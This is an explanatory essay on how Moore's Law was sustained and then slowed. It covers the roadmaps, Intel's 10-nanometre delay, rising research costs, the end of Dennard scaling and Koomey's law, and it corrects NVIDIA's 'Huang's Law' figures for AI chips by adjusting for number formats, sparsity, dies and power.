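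The red entries in the roadmaps fit this description well. Keeping to the trend meant reaching a certain density by a certain year, and the roadmap turned that promise into a required line width or defect rate that nobody yet knew how to achieve. Laboratories could then seek money to solve the problem. But Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow and then lose their power to coordinate people. The theory explains how a promise attracts effort, but it can't be used to predict which promises will be met.

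The historian Paul Ceruzzi challenged such social explanations in a 2005 essay, *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*. Most historians of technology reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Ceruzzi pointed out that chip density had grown at a nearly steady exponential rate for over 40 years while politics, the economy and the industry had changed greatly. That steadiness is hard to explain if social conditions determined the pace.

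Kevin Kelly raises a similar possibility on his website, The Technium, with an example from space travel. A curve of past progress correctly predicted a Moon landing nearly a third of a century earlier than even enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke expected. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or showed a trend rooted in technology. The Moon landing is weak evidence of such a trend, however, because the United States had set itself a public deadline and spent heavily to meet it.

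### What the expectation explains

The yearly doubling up to 1975 happened before companies acted on the expectation set by Moore's Law, so the expectation cannot have caused it. That growth was faster than any the industry managed afterwards, and lower costs gave companies reason enough to pursue it without a shared timetable.

The expectation better explains when companies invested and why they did so together, as in the move from three-year to two-year generations in the 1990s. The roadmaps probably weren't the only cause of that move, because booming sales of personal computers also gave chipmakers more money and a stronger reason to hurry.

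The shared target gave engineers a reason to look for ways to keep shrinking transistors but did not guarantee that they would find them. Their success depended on what light, chemicals and silicon can do, on steady improvements in factories, and on the fact that smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, which remained true until the mid-2000s. Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum that yields rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80 and 90% by 2015. Lithography machines cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier, but they also patterned wafers 100 times as fast, so the machine cost of patterning each wafer stayed about the same.

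MacKenzie accepts this limit. He notes that many widely held predictions about technology fail, and that the material world partly determines which ones succeed. Several predictions about lithography failed in this way. In the late 1970s, engineers expected optical lithography, which prints with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies spent heavily on alternatives. But optical lithography kept improving, and the industry went on using it.

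The opposite happened with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. The industry had expected to use it as early as 2004, according to Mack, but chipmakers did not bring it into volume production until 2018 and 2019. One of the main obstacles was making the light bright enough. In the meantime, they printed the finest patterns with the older light in two or more steps, and two steps took twice as long as one.

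A shared date can also fail for economic reasons. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they aimed to start moving from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers in 2012. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a factory could make more chips in each batch. But toolmakers would have had to redesign almost every machine for a handful of customers, who would then need fewer machines. The companies gave up the plan in the mid-2010s. In the earlier example, every supplier made money if all five met the date. An announced date gives suppliers no reason to invest if they expect to lose money even when everyone is on time.

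### Intel's delay at 10 nanometres

Intel had as much reason as any company to stay on schedule, and it had more money than most to spend on doing so. It began selling 14-nanometre processors in 2014 and planned to follow them with 10-nanometre ones in 2016. In early 2015 Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, described plans to move on to 7 nanometres. Laws took this as a sign that Moore's Law would last until at least the end of the decade.

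That July, Intel postponed the 10-nanometre generation to the second half of 2017. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said generations were now taking closer to two and a half years than two. Intel shipped a small number of 10-nanometre processors in 2018 but did not sell them in volume until 2019. Its 7-nanometre process, which it renamed Intel 4, reached the market in December 2023.

Intel kept Moore's Law as its target throughout the delay. In 2017 it argued that it could take longer over each generation and still keep up, as long as each one more than doubled transistor density. It had designed the 10-nanometre process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors per unit area as the 14-nanometre one. At a doubling every two years, a 2.7-fold increase takes about 2.9 years, so a launch in 2017 would have been on schedule. The actual wait of five years corresponds to a doubling every three and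 a half years.

The large increase in density made the chips harder to manufacture. Intel was still using the older lithography, so it had to build some of the finest patterns in four or more steps. Each extra step was another chance for misalignment or defects, and too few of the chips worked. Intel's executives later said the density target had been too ambitious.

TSMC began volume production at a similar density in 2018, so chips this dense were physically possible. It got there in smaller steps, with an intermediate generation the year before. American memory makers had made much the same mistake as Intel when they tried to introduce the next generation's techniques early, in the 64-kilobit chip. In MacKenzie's supercomputer example, the expected rate discouraged designers from attempting too much. A company behind the trend has the opposite incentive, because it needs a larger step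 to catch up. Intel's attempt to keep up with Moore's Law therefore probably contributed to the delay.

### How much more research each doubling needed

Even when the industry kept to its schedule, doing so took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more. They define research productivity as the growth that a given amount of research produces:

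research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

For the growth rate, they used a doubling every two years, which is about 35% a year on a logarithmic scale. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. This removes any increase in spending that only reflects higher pay. For example, if spending rises 50-fold while wages rise fivefold, the effective number of researchers rises tenfold. For companies with many lines of business, they used patents to estimate how much of the research spending went to semiconductors.

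By this measure, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up the same rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start, so research productivity fell to about one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. Those 43 years included between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling needed, on average, about 14% more researchers than the one before.

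These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if companies had never increased their research. Productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35%, so each 1% increase in density made further progress about 0.2% harder. If difficulty depended only on the density already reached, and the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, then after t years:

density = starting density × (1 + 0.068t)^5.15

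After 43 years, density would have grown about 1,100-fold, or roughly ten doublings instead of more than 21. By then each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

This weakens Ceruzzi's argument from the steadiness of the trend. The growth in density looked steady, but companies had to increase their research enormously to keep it that way. A shared expectation helps explain why they did, since any company that stopped increasing its research could expect to fall behind. The expectation does not guarantee that companies can always afford the next increase.

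The research blog Nintil questions whether the figures show that ideas were getting harder to find. Intel spent far more on research than any other company in the data, so the total depends heavily on how well Intel used its money. Some companies may instead have become worse at research. Nintil also doubts that companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices belong in the data, since they may never have made a chip that set a density record.

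If the second objection is right and such companies accounted for a growing share of the spending, the 18-fold increase overstates the extra effort that went into density. Bloom and colleagues tried narrower and broader definitions of the relevant research, and productivity fell under all of them, though by different amounts. The first objection is harder to settle with industry totals, because wasted research and harder problems both appear as more spending for the same growth. Intel's later trouble at 10 nanometres makes waste more plausible, but the data end in 2014, before most of that delay.

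## 2005 to 2025: power savings end and transistor growth slows

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor reduced its power use, so chipmakers could keep adding more without overheating the chip. That saving then largely ended, although transistors continued to shrink. In the following years, clock speeds levelled off, energy efficiency improved more slowly, and transistors stopped getting much cheaper.

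### Why smaller transistors used less power

A transistor's gate holds electric charge, like a small capacitor. Each switch moves that charge, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance C and the square of the voltage V. For a transistor that switches f times a second:

power ∝ C × V² × f

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. Their rule, now called Dennard scaling, divides every length and voltage by the same factor k and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move at the same speed.

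The gate has 1/k² of its former area, but its insulating layer is only 1/k as thick, so capacitance falls by a factor of k. V² falls by a factor of k². Electrons travel 1/k of the distance, so the transistor can switch k times as often. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × V² × switching frequency, so it changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Since k² of the new transistors fit into the area of one old one, power per unit area stays constant.

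Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5, comparing transistors with gate insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller transistor, its curves closely matched the larger one's. By the rule, 25 of the smaller transistors would use no more power than the one they replaced.

### The same calculation at a fixed voltage

A new manufacturing generation normally cut line widths to about 70% of their previous size, which makes k about 1.4. The table shows how one generation changes power if voltage falls with size and if voltage stays fixed.

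| Change in one generation | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ = 0.35 | 1/k = 0.7 | 1/k = 0.7 |
| Switches per second | k = 1.4 | k = 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² = 0.5 | 1 | 1/k = 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² = 2 | k² = 2 | k² = 2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² = 2 | k = 1.4 |

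At a fixed voltage, a chip of constant size that uses 100 watts will use 200 after one generation and 400 after two. If designers hold the clock speed constant, power rises only to 140 and then 200 watts. Even then, they would have to leave half the transistors idle after two generations, and about 65% after three, to keep the chip at 100 watts. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. The chip-technology company Rambus quotes an estimate that energy efficiency can then improve by only 40% per generation, which is the factor of 1.4 in the table.

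If generations arrive every two years, energy efficiency doubles every 1.3 years under Dennard scaling but only every four years at a fixed voltage. The lines fitted to data on real transistors in Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) imply a similar change, with switching energy halving every 1.3 years at first and every 3.2 years later. The earlier rate matches Dennard scaling this closely partly by luck, because generations were often three years apart and voltage did not always fall as Dennard scaling requires. The later rate is faster than one halving every four years because voltage still fell a little.

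### Why leakage kept the voltage up

A transistor is supposed to conduct only when its gate voltage is above its threshold voltage, but some current leaks through below it. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier inside a switched-off transistor. Lowering the threshold voltage lowers that barrier, so leakage rises exponentially.

Dennard and colleagues had already reported that leakage did not follow their rule, because it depends on temperature rather than size. Dividing the absolute temperature by k would have fixed this, but for k = 5 the chip would have to be cooled to below −210 °C. Current would then no longer have followed its own rule.

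Leakage hardly mattered while threshold voltages were high. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) estimates that raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts reduces leakage 100-fold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. In Dennard's experiment, the threshold fell from about 2 volts to 0.4, where leakage is still only about 1/100,000 of the current at the threshold. Halving the threshold to 0.2 volts would multiply leakage by about 300, and halving it again to 0.1 would multiply it by another 18.

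Lowering the supply voltage alone would have made the chip slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. Designers therefore had to choose the two voltages together. Horowitz and colleagues report that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of the power used for switching, so engineers deliberately accepted much of the leakage in fast chips.

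Current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer. According to Shape of Code, this leak becomes significant once the layer is less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers began using materials such as hafnium oxide, which give the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. This let transistors keep shrinking but did not remove the limit on the threshold voltage.

Processors in the 130-nanometre generation of 2001 ran at about 1.3 volts. If the voltage had kept falling by 30% with each generation, it would have been about 0.05 volts nine generations later, when chipmakers reached 5 nanometres. Instead, chips of that generation run at around 0.7 volts.

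### From faster clocks to more cores

Chipmakers departed from Dennard's rule before leakage became a problem. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, partly so that new chips would work with existing ones. They could do this because a different type of circuit, CMOS, had cut a processor's power roughly tenfold.

Designers also raised clock frequency much faster than improvements in transistors alone allowed, by splitting the processing of each instruction into more and shorter steps so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. Intel's 386 of 1985 used two steps, and a later version of the Pentium 4 used more than 30.

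Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, calculated how much power per unit area should have risen between the 386 and a Pentium 4. Line widths shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock frequency rose 200-fold, which implies an increase by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4², or 200. The actual increase by 2005 was just over 32-fold, because engineers found other savings, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

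Designers could not sustain even that increase. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, and clock frequencies levelled off at around 4 billion cycles a second, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). Most engineers date the end of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007, though voltage had begun to fall more slowly several years earlier.

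Engineers had anticipated the problem. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that explained why the threshold voltage could not keep shrinking. Nobody knew whether someone would find a way around it. A forecaster could have identified the limit in 1974 but would have had trouble predicting when it would take effect.

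Chips still gained transistors, and designers used many of them to put several processor cores on one chip. Two cores can do up to twice the work of one, while enlarging a single core brings a much smaller gain. After removing the effect of better manufacturing, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance rose with the 0.37th power of the number of transistors, so doubling the transistors in one core made it only 29% faster.

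Two cores can also do the same work as one for less power. Suppose halving the clock frequency allows a 30% lower voltage. Two slow cores then match one fast core while using about half the switching power, since 0.7² = 0.49.

These gains depend on dividing the work between cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 16 cores run it only 6.4 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

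### Koomey's law

In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published a record of the efficiency of computers built from 1946 to 2009. Computations per unit of electricity at full load had doubled about every 1.57 years, a regularity now called Koomey's law. Dennard scaling can explain only the later part of this trend, because the earliest machines used vacuum tubes rather than transistors.

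*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) traces the energy per operation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in accelerators such as NVIDIA's P100 of 2016. This roughly matches the law, since seventy years of efficiency doubling every 1.57 years would reduce 100 joules to about 4 picojoules. The comparison is loose because an "operation" on an early computer was not the same task as one on a modern accelerator.

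Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD later found that efficiency at full load had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that pace, efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the earlier pace. The new doubling time lies between the 1.3 years of ideal Dennard scaling and the four years of a fixed voltage, as one would expect if better designs and small voltage cuts partly made up for the end of Dennard scaling. Laptops improved faster in ordinary use because they were designed to save power when idle, but that helps little in a data centre where chips are kept busy.

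Katti and colleagues expect the trend to flatten further as today's transistors approach their minimum energy per operation. Companies can still get more computing by buying more chips and electricity. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) reports that six of the largest data-centre operators were on track to spend over $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set the year before.

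### The slowdown in transistor counts

The end of Dennard scaling did not immediately slow growth in transistor counts. Danowitz and colleagues found that the number of transistors on commercial microprocessors grew 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 386, doubling about every 1.8 years. Smaller features alone would have increased it almost 4,000-fold. Larger dies and denser layouts accounted for the rest.

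In October 2026 Koomey presented the first results from a new processor database built with researchers at MIT, and concluded that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". The main chart, in Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026), compares the geometric mean number of transistors per general-purpose processor (CPU) in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the transistor counts, so a few huge chips do not dominate.

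The chart also includes a straight line fitted to all 50 years, but only the yearly means can show a recent slowdown. Other researchers can now check those means because MIT released the database, which covers GPUs as well as CPUs, to the public on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, *MIT processor database just released*, 2026).

The Stochastic Parrot's automated analysis, *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that transistor counts in Wikipedia's list of microprocessors doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. When the analysis split the list at its median year, the doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier part and 2.44 in the later part. These rates amount to 28-fold and 17-fold growth per decade, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

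The test had little power to detect a slowdown. The fitted line accounted for only 35% of the variation in the later part of the list, down from 88%, probably because "microprocessor" had come to cover very different products. The result is therefore consistent with the slowdown that Koomey reports. Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between manufacturing generations is increasing, which also supports a slowdown.

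### Whether Moore's Law is dead

In September 2022, while defending the prices of new graphics cards, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "Moore's law is dead. It's completely over" (Wilson, 2026, *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang*). He was talking about performance for a given price, which, under his version of the law, should double every year and a half.

Chipmakers that defend Moore's Law usually define it differently from its critics, by transistor density or by the number of transistors in a package. A 2019 TSMC article argued that the law was not dead because it concerned density. In 2022, days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the law was dead, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, called it alive and well. He expected the number of transistors in a package to grow from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, and some of the growth can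 come from putting more dies in each package. At the end of 2023, Gelsinger said that doubling was taking closer to three years.

Both sides had commercial reasons for their choice of measure. NVIDIA had to explain its prices, while Intel and TSMC wanted customers for their next manufacturing generation. But the measures had in fact diverged, as the cost per transistor shows.

In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the think tank CSET estimated what a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, would charge for a large chip with the same number of transistors in each generation:

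| Generation | Volume production began | Price per wafer | Price of the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 2004 | $1,650 | $2,433 |
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | $2,891 | $453 |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 |

The price of the chip halved about every 2.9 years between 2004 and 2011. It took the next seven years to halve again, and then it stopped falling. TSMC's 5-nanometre process fitted about 1.8 times as many transistors into the same area as its 7-nanometre process, but a wafer cost about 1.8 times as much. Buyers therefore no longer got cheaper transistors, as Huang said, even though density was still rising quickly, as TSMC said.

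These are model estimates, and they show costs continuing to fall past 28 nanometres, where Milind Shah's figures level off. Both sets of figures show that most of the earlier cost saving had gone by 2020.

Growth in processor speed slowed even more. In their standard textbook, Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that the performance of a single processor core grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, doubling every 1.7 years. By the late 2010s it was growing by about 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years. The practical benefit of Moore's Law for programs that run on one core had nearly disappeared, even though transistor counts were still doubling every two or three years.

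Engineers working on new materials still measure their progress against Moore's Law. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) applies it to experimental processors made from semiconductors only a few atoms thick. The first of these, in 2017, had 115 transistors, so doubling every two years would give 1,840 by 2025. The paper finds that transistor counts have grown at a comparable rate. But these processors run at about a hundredth of the clock frequency of silicon chips with similar transistor counts, so matching Moore's Law does not make them competitive.

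### Why designers turned to specialised chips

Once heat limits a chip's power, the chip can get faster only if each operation takes less energy.

A general-purpose core uses most of its energy on work other than arithmetic. Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that a simple instruction on a 45-nanometre processor took about 70 picojoules, of which adding two 32-bit numbers accounted for about 0.1. The processor used the rest for tasks such as fetching the instruction, moving data and controlling the order of work.

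A specialised chip can avoid much of this overhead because its designers know in advance what it will do. Hennessy says such designs won because one instruction can direct many arithmetic units at once, the chip can do more arithmetic each time it reads from memory, and it needs less circuitry for guessing which instruction will come next. These features suit the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2005 that specialised hardware could improve both speed and energy use, whereas most other ways of saving energy made a chip slower.

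Slower progress in general-purpose processors also made specialised chips a better investment. If a specialised chip is ten times as fast as general-purpose processors and its design never changes, they need 3.3 doublings in speed to catch up. At the 1990s pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, they catch up in less than six years, and the chip's designers lose part of that time to development. At one doubling every 20 years, the advantage lasts more than 60 years. The designers still have to sell enough chips to recover their costs, so specialisation is profitable only for tasks with many users or a few very large ones.

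### What software and algorithms can add

*There's plenty of room at the top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) identified three ways to keep improving computer performance once shrinking transistors no longer did so: writing software that runs faster, finding better algorithms and designing hardware around the task.

The paper's main example is a program that multiplies two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. A simple version in Python, a language designed for ease of use, took about seven hours on a computer with 18 cores. Rewriting it in C, which runs closer to the hardware, cut the time to nine minutes. Dividing the work among the cores reduced it to 70 seconds, and reorganising the work to make better use of nearby memory reduced it to under four seconds. Using instructions that process several numbers at once reduced it to 0.41 seconds.

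The final program was about 63,000 times as fast on the same computer. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about 32 years of Moore's Law at one doubling every two years. Most software runs slower than it could because programmers were able to save time by relying on faster processors.

Leiserson and colleagues do not expect such gains to arrive as regularly as those from shrinking transistors. A new generation of transistors used to speed up almost every program, while a better algorithm helps only the programs that use it. The gains also get smaller as programmers run out of waste to remove, much as Moore expected engineers to run out of wasted space on a chip. AI developers already use highly optimised routines for matrix multiplication, so they have most of the gain in this example.

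The changes can also be hard to organise, because improving one layer of a system often means rewriting layers that someone else owns. Leiserson and colleagues therefore expect the best opportunities in large components that one company controls, where it can make the changes and keep the benefits. Koomey likewise argues that further gains will require new business models and forms of organisation as well as new technology.

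## 2016 to 2024: Huang's Law and the sources of AI chip gains

While improvement in general-purpose processors was slowing, NVIDIA reported gains in AI chips that far outpaced Moore's Law. IoT World Today reported that Jensen Huang said at the 2024 Computex trade show that AI computing had increased 1,000 times in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on a 2016 chip to 20,000 trillion on the new Blackwell generation. Huang's Law is the expectation that AI chips will keep improving at roughly this pace. IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularised it, according to Merritt's NVIDIA blog article *Heeding Huang's Law*.

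Huang's Law has no agreed rate. Huang's 2024 figures imply a doubling about every ten months. In 2023, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, had claimed a thousandfold gain over ten years, which is a doubling every year. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang later said AI had advanced "1 million times" in ten years, without explaining what he was measuring. That would be a doubling every six months.

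The 2024 version is the easiest to check because it compares two known chips, the P100 and the B200. NVIDIA sold the P100 as a plug-in card with 18.7 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, which rounds to Huang's 19, and in a faster version with 21.2 trillion. The B200 reaches 20,000 trillion in a 1,200-watt version, while Glenn K. Lockwood lists 18,000 trillion for the 1,000-watt one. The gain is between about 850 and 1,070 times, depending on which versions are compared. The choice of version matters much less than the change in what Huang counted, from operations on 16-bit numbers for the P100 to operations on 4-bit numbers with sparsity for the B200.

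### How each change makes a chip faster

Halving the length of the numbers a chip multiplies cuts the circuitry and energy needed to about a quarter, because in long multiplication every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) uses Mark Horowitz's estimates that, on a 45-nanometre chip, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, two 16-bit ones 1.1, and two 8-bit whole numbers 0.2. The circuitry and energy needed to add numbers and move them around the chip fall only in proportion to the numbers' length, which helps explain why halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed rather than quadrupling it.

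Tensor cores save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Dally puts a GPU's overhead for fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its numbers at about 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic the instruction then performs:

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead as share of total | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
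| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| Four-by-four matrix step | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |

The original tensor-core instruction, which operates on matrices, cut the energy per operation to about one-fourteenth that of a single multiply-and-add on numbers of the same bit length.

Developers have to change a model before it can use the chip's sparsity support. They first train it normally, then set the two smallest of every four weights (the numbers a model learns) to zero. They train it again so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. Dally tried for several years to make hardware skip zeros wherever they occurred, but managing the irregular pattern added too much overhead. Requiring two zeros in every four weights solved that problem but limited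 the gain to a factor of two.

Besides relying on finer manufacturing, designers can use more silicon. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and its successor the H100's 814, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. Both are close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. NVIDIA got past this limit in the B200 by joining two dies of about that size with a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second, which lets software treat them as one GPU. Finally, a chip can do more work if its cooling lets it use more power. BINUS University's *NVIDIA Tesla P100* lists the P100 card's rated power as 250 watts, while the B200's is as much as 1,200 watts.

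### Dally's split of the gain

In his 2023 talk, Dally divided NVIDIA's thousandfold gain among four sources. His comparison began with the K20X of 2012, which ran 3.94 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, and ended with the H100, which ran 4,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended it to the B200:

| Source | Gain to the H100 | Gain to the B200 | Share of doublings to the B200 |
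|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions, including tensor cores | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity support | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Second die | none | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

The factors multiply to totals that agree with the chips' listed speeds, which rose 1,015-fold to the H100 and about 5,080-fold to the B200. But Dally may have calculated the 12.5 for complex instructions by dividing 1,000 by the other three factors, which gives exactly that number. If so, the agreement is weak confirmation. Still, 12.5 is plausible, since the energy figures above imply a gain of about 14.

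The factor of 32 for number formats is harder to defend. In his lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally derived it from the energy of multiplication, with a fourfold saving from 32 to 16 bits, another from 16 to 8, and almost another from 8 to 4. Together these savings would give a factor of nearly 64, not 32. The same three halvings make a finished chip only about 8 times faster.

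Dally's 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which provides another check on his factors. All of them except the second die describe work done per unit of energy, and these multiply to 2,400, about twice the stated gain. If the factor for number formats is 8 instead of 32, they multiply to 600, about half the stated gain. The true contribution of number formats is probably between 8 and 32, and the whole split is only a rough guide.

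Manufacturing contributed little by any of these calculations. Dally measured only a threefold gain in performance per watt between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre nodes, although their names suggest a sevenfold improvement. He noted that the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the more meaningful measure, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

Huang's Law still depends partly on Moore's Law. The journalist Joel Hruska argued in 2020 that it could not exist separately, as The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* recounts. Dally's factor of 3 includes the energy saved by finer manufacturing, but not the benefit of fitting more transistors on a chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the A100 has 54 billion, on dies of nearly the same size. NVIDIA needed the extra transistors for more and larger tensor cores, so some of the gain that Dally attributes to instructions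 also depended on denser chips.

### The thousandfold gain after correction

Correcting Huang's comparison takes two steps. Without sparsity, NVIDIA rates the B200 at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4, half the headline figure. Multiplying each chip's speed by the bits in its numbers then gives:

P100: 19 trillion × 16 bits = 304 trillion bit-operations per second

B200: 10,000 trillion × 4 bits = 40,000 trillion bit-operations per second

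The gain is about 132 times. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that US export rules for AI chips use the same measure, also without sparsity. As a check, both chips can be compared in FP16, where the 1,000-watt B200 reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about 120 times the speed of the P100 card. The small difference comes from using the lower-power version.

The corrected figure still includes the effects of the second die and the extra power. The table adjusts for each separately, because the second die accounts for much of the extra power and dividing by both would count the second die twice.

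| Measure | Gain, 2016 to 2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's comparison | 1,053 times | 0.80 years |
| Without sparsity | 526 times | 0.88 years |
| Without sparsity, in bit-operations | 132 times | 1.14 years |
| The same, per die | 66 times | 1.32 years |
| The same, per watt of rated power | 27 times | 1.67 years |

Even the smallest of these gains exceeds the 16-fold increase that doubling every two years would have produced. Huang was therefore right that AI chips had outpaced Moore's Law, but they did so by much less than he suggested.

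The gain was also uneven. NVIDIA's A100 came out in 2020, halfway through the period, and runs 1,248 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Applying the same corrections to each half gives:

| Measure | Gain, 2016 to 2020 | Doubling time | Gain, 2020 to 2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline speed | 66 times | 0.7 years | 16 times | 1.0 years |
| Without sparsity, in bit-operations | 16 times | 1.0 years | 8 times | 1.3 years |
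| The same, per die | 16 times | 1.0 years | 4 times | 2.0 years |
| The same, per watt | 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.7 times | 2.8 years |

Tensor cores, which the P100 did not have, arrived in the first half of the period. In the second half, computing per die doubled every two years, no faster than Moore's Law, and computing per watt grew even more slowly. Each rate is based on only two chips, so the exact doubling times are uncertain, but growth in both measures clearly slowed while the headline speed kept doubling every year.

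In the last step, from the H100 to the B200, headline speed rose fivefold, from 4,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled the speed, and adding a second die doubled it again. Each die was only 1.25 times as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers. Dally said in his 2026 lecture that NVIDIA had "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as one GPU.

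### The critique of Huang's Law

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's choice of chips and measure. His comparison uses five GPUs or GPU generations and leaves out many years and products. It also takes each generation's speed in the shortest number format available. This gives growth of 138% a year, whereas the fastest rate they found among 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs was 73%, for FP16 with sparsity. Over eight years, speed would increase about 1,030-fold at 138% a year and 80-fold at 73%.

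They consider it questionable to mix number formats when measuring past gains and wrong to do so when predicting future ones, because numbers cannot keep getting shorter. The second objection is much stronger. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic did give buyers faster results, but extending the 138% rate assumes that similar switches will continue indefinitely.

Huang's measure can also miss improvements. In 2025 NVIDIA released Blackwell Ultra, a revised version of the B200's design. Its FP4 speed with sparsity stayed at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, so it was no improvement by Huang's measure. Without sparsity, FP4 speed rose by half, to 15,000 trillion FLOP/s, while FP8 speed stayed the same. A forecaster could therefore calculate growth of either zero or 50% for the same chip, depending on which speed they used.

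In 2020, Hruska also argued that it was too early to declare a law after three or four years, or even after the eight years that Dally's data then covered, and he doubted that AI chips could keep improving at the same pace. Headline speed kept doubling every year until 2024, but growth per die and per watt slowed after 2020, which suggests that he was right to doubt how long the underlying gains could last.

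### When shorter numbers are a real gain

The bit-operation correction counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit operation. This can understate the gain for someone running a model, who gets the full benefit of the extra speed if the model's answers are equally good in both formats.

Keeping the answers equally good is hard because four bits can represent only 16 values. In his lecture, Dally described two techniques that help. One is to give up accuracy on rare extreme values. Suppose a model's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8 but most lie close to zero. Sixteen evenly spaced values across the whole range are about 0.11 apart. If the chip instead treats everything beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, the values are only about 0.03 apart. Large weights become less accurate, but the more common small ones become about four times as accurate. Dally says choosing the cut-off well makes four bits almost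 as good as six.

The other technique is to give each small group of numbers its own scale. Developers used to choose one scale for a whole layer of a neural network, so a few large weights could make all the others less accurate. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number. Counting 4.5 bits instead of 4 raises the corrected gain from 132 to 148 times.

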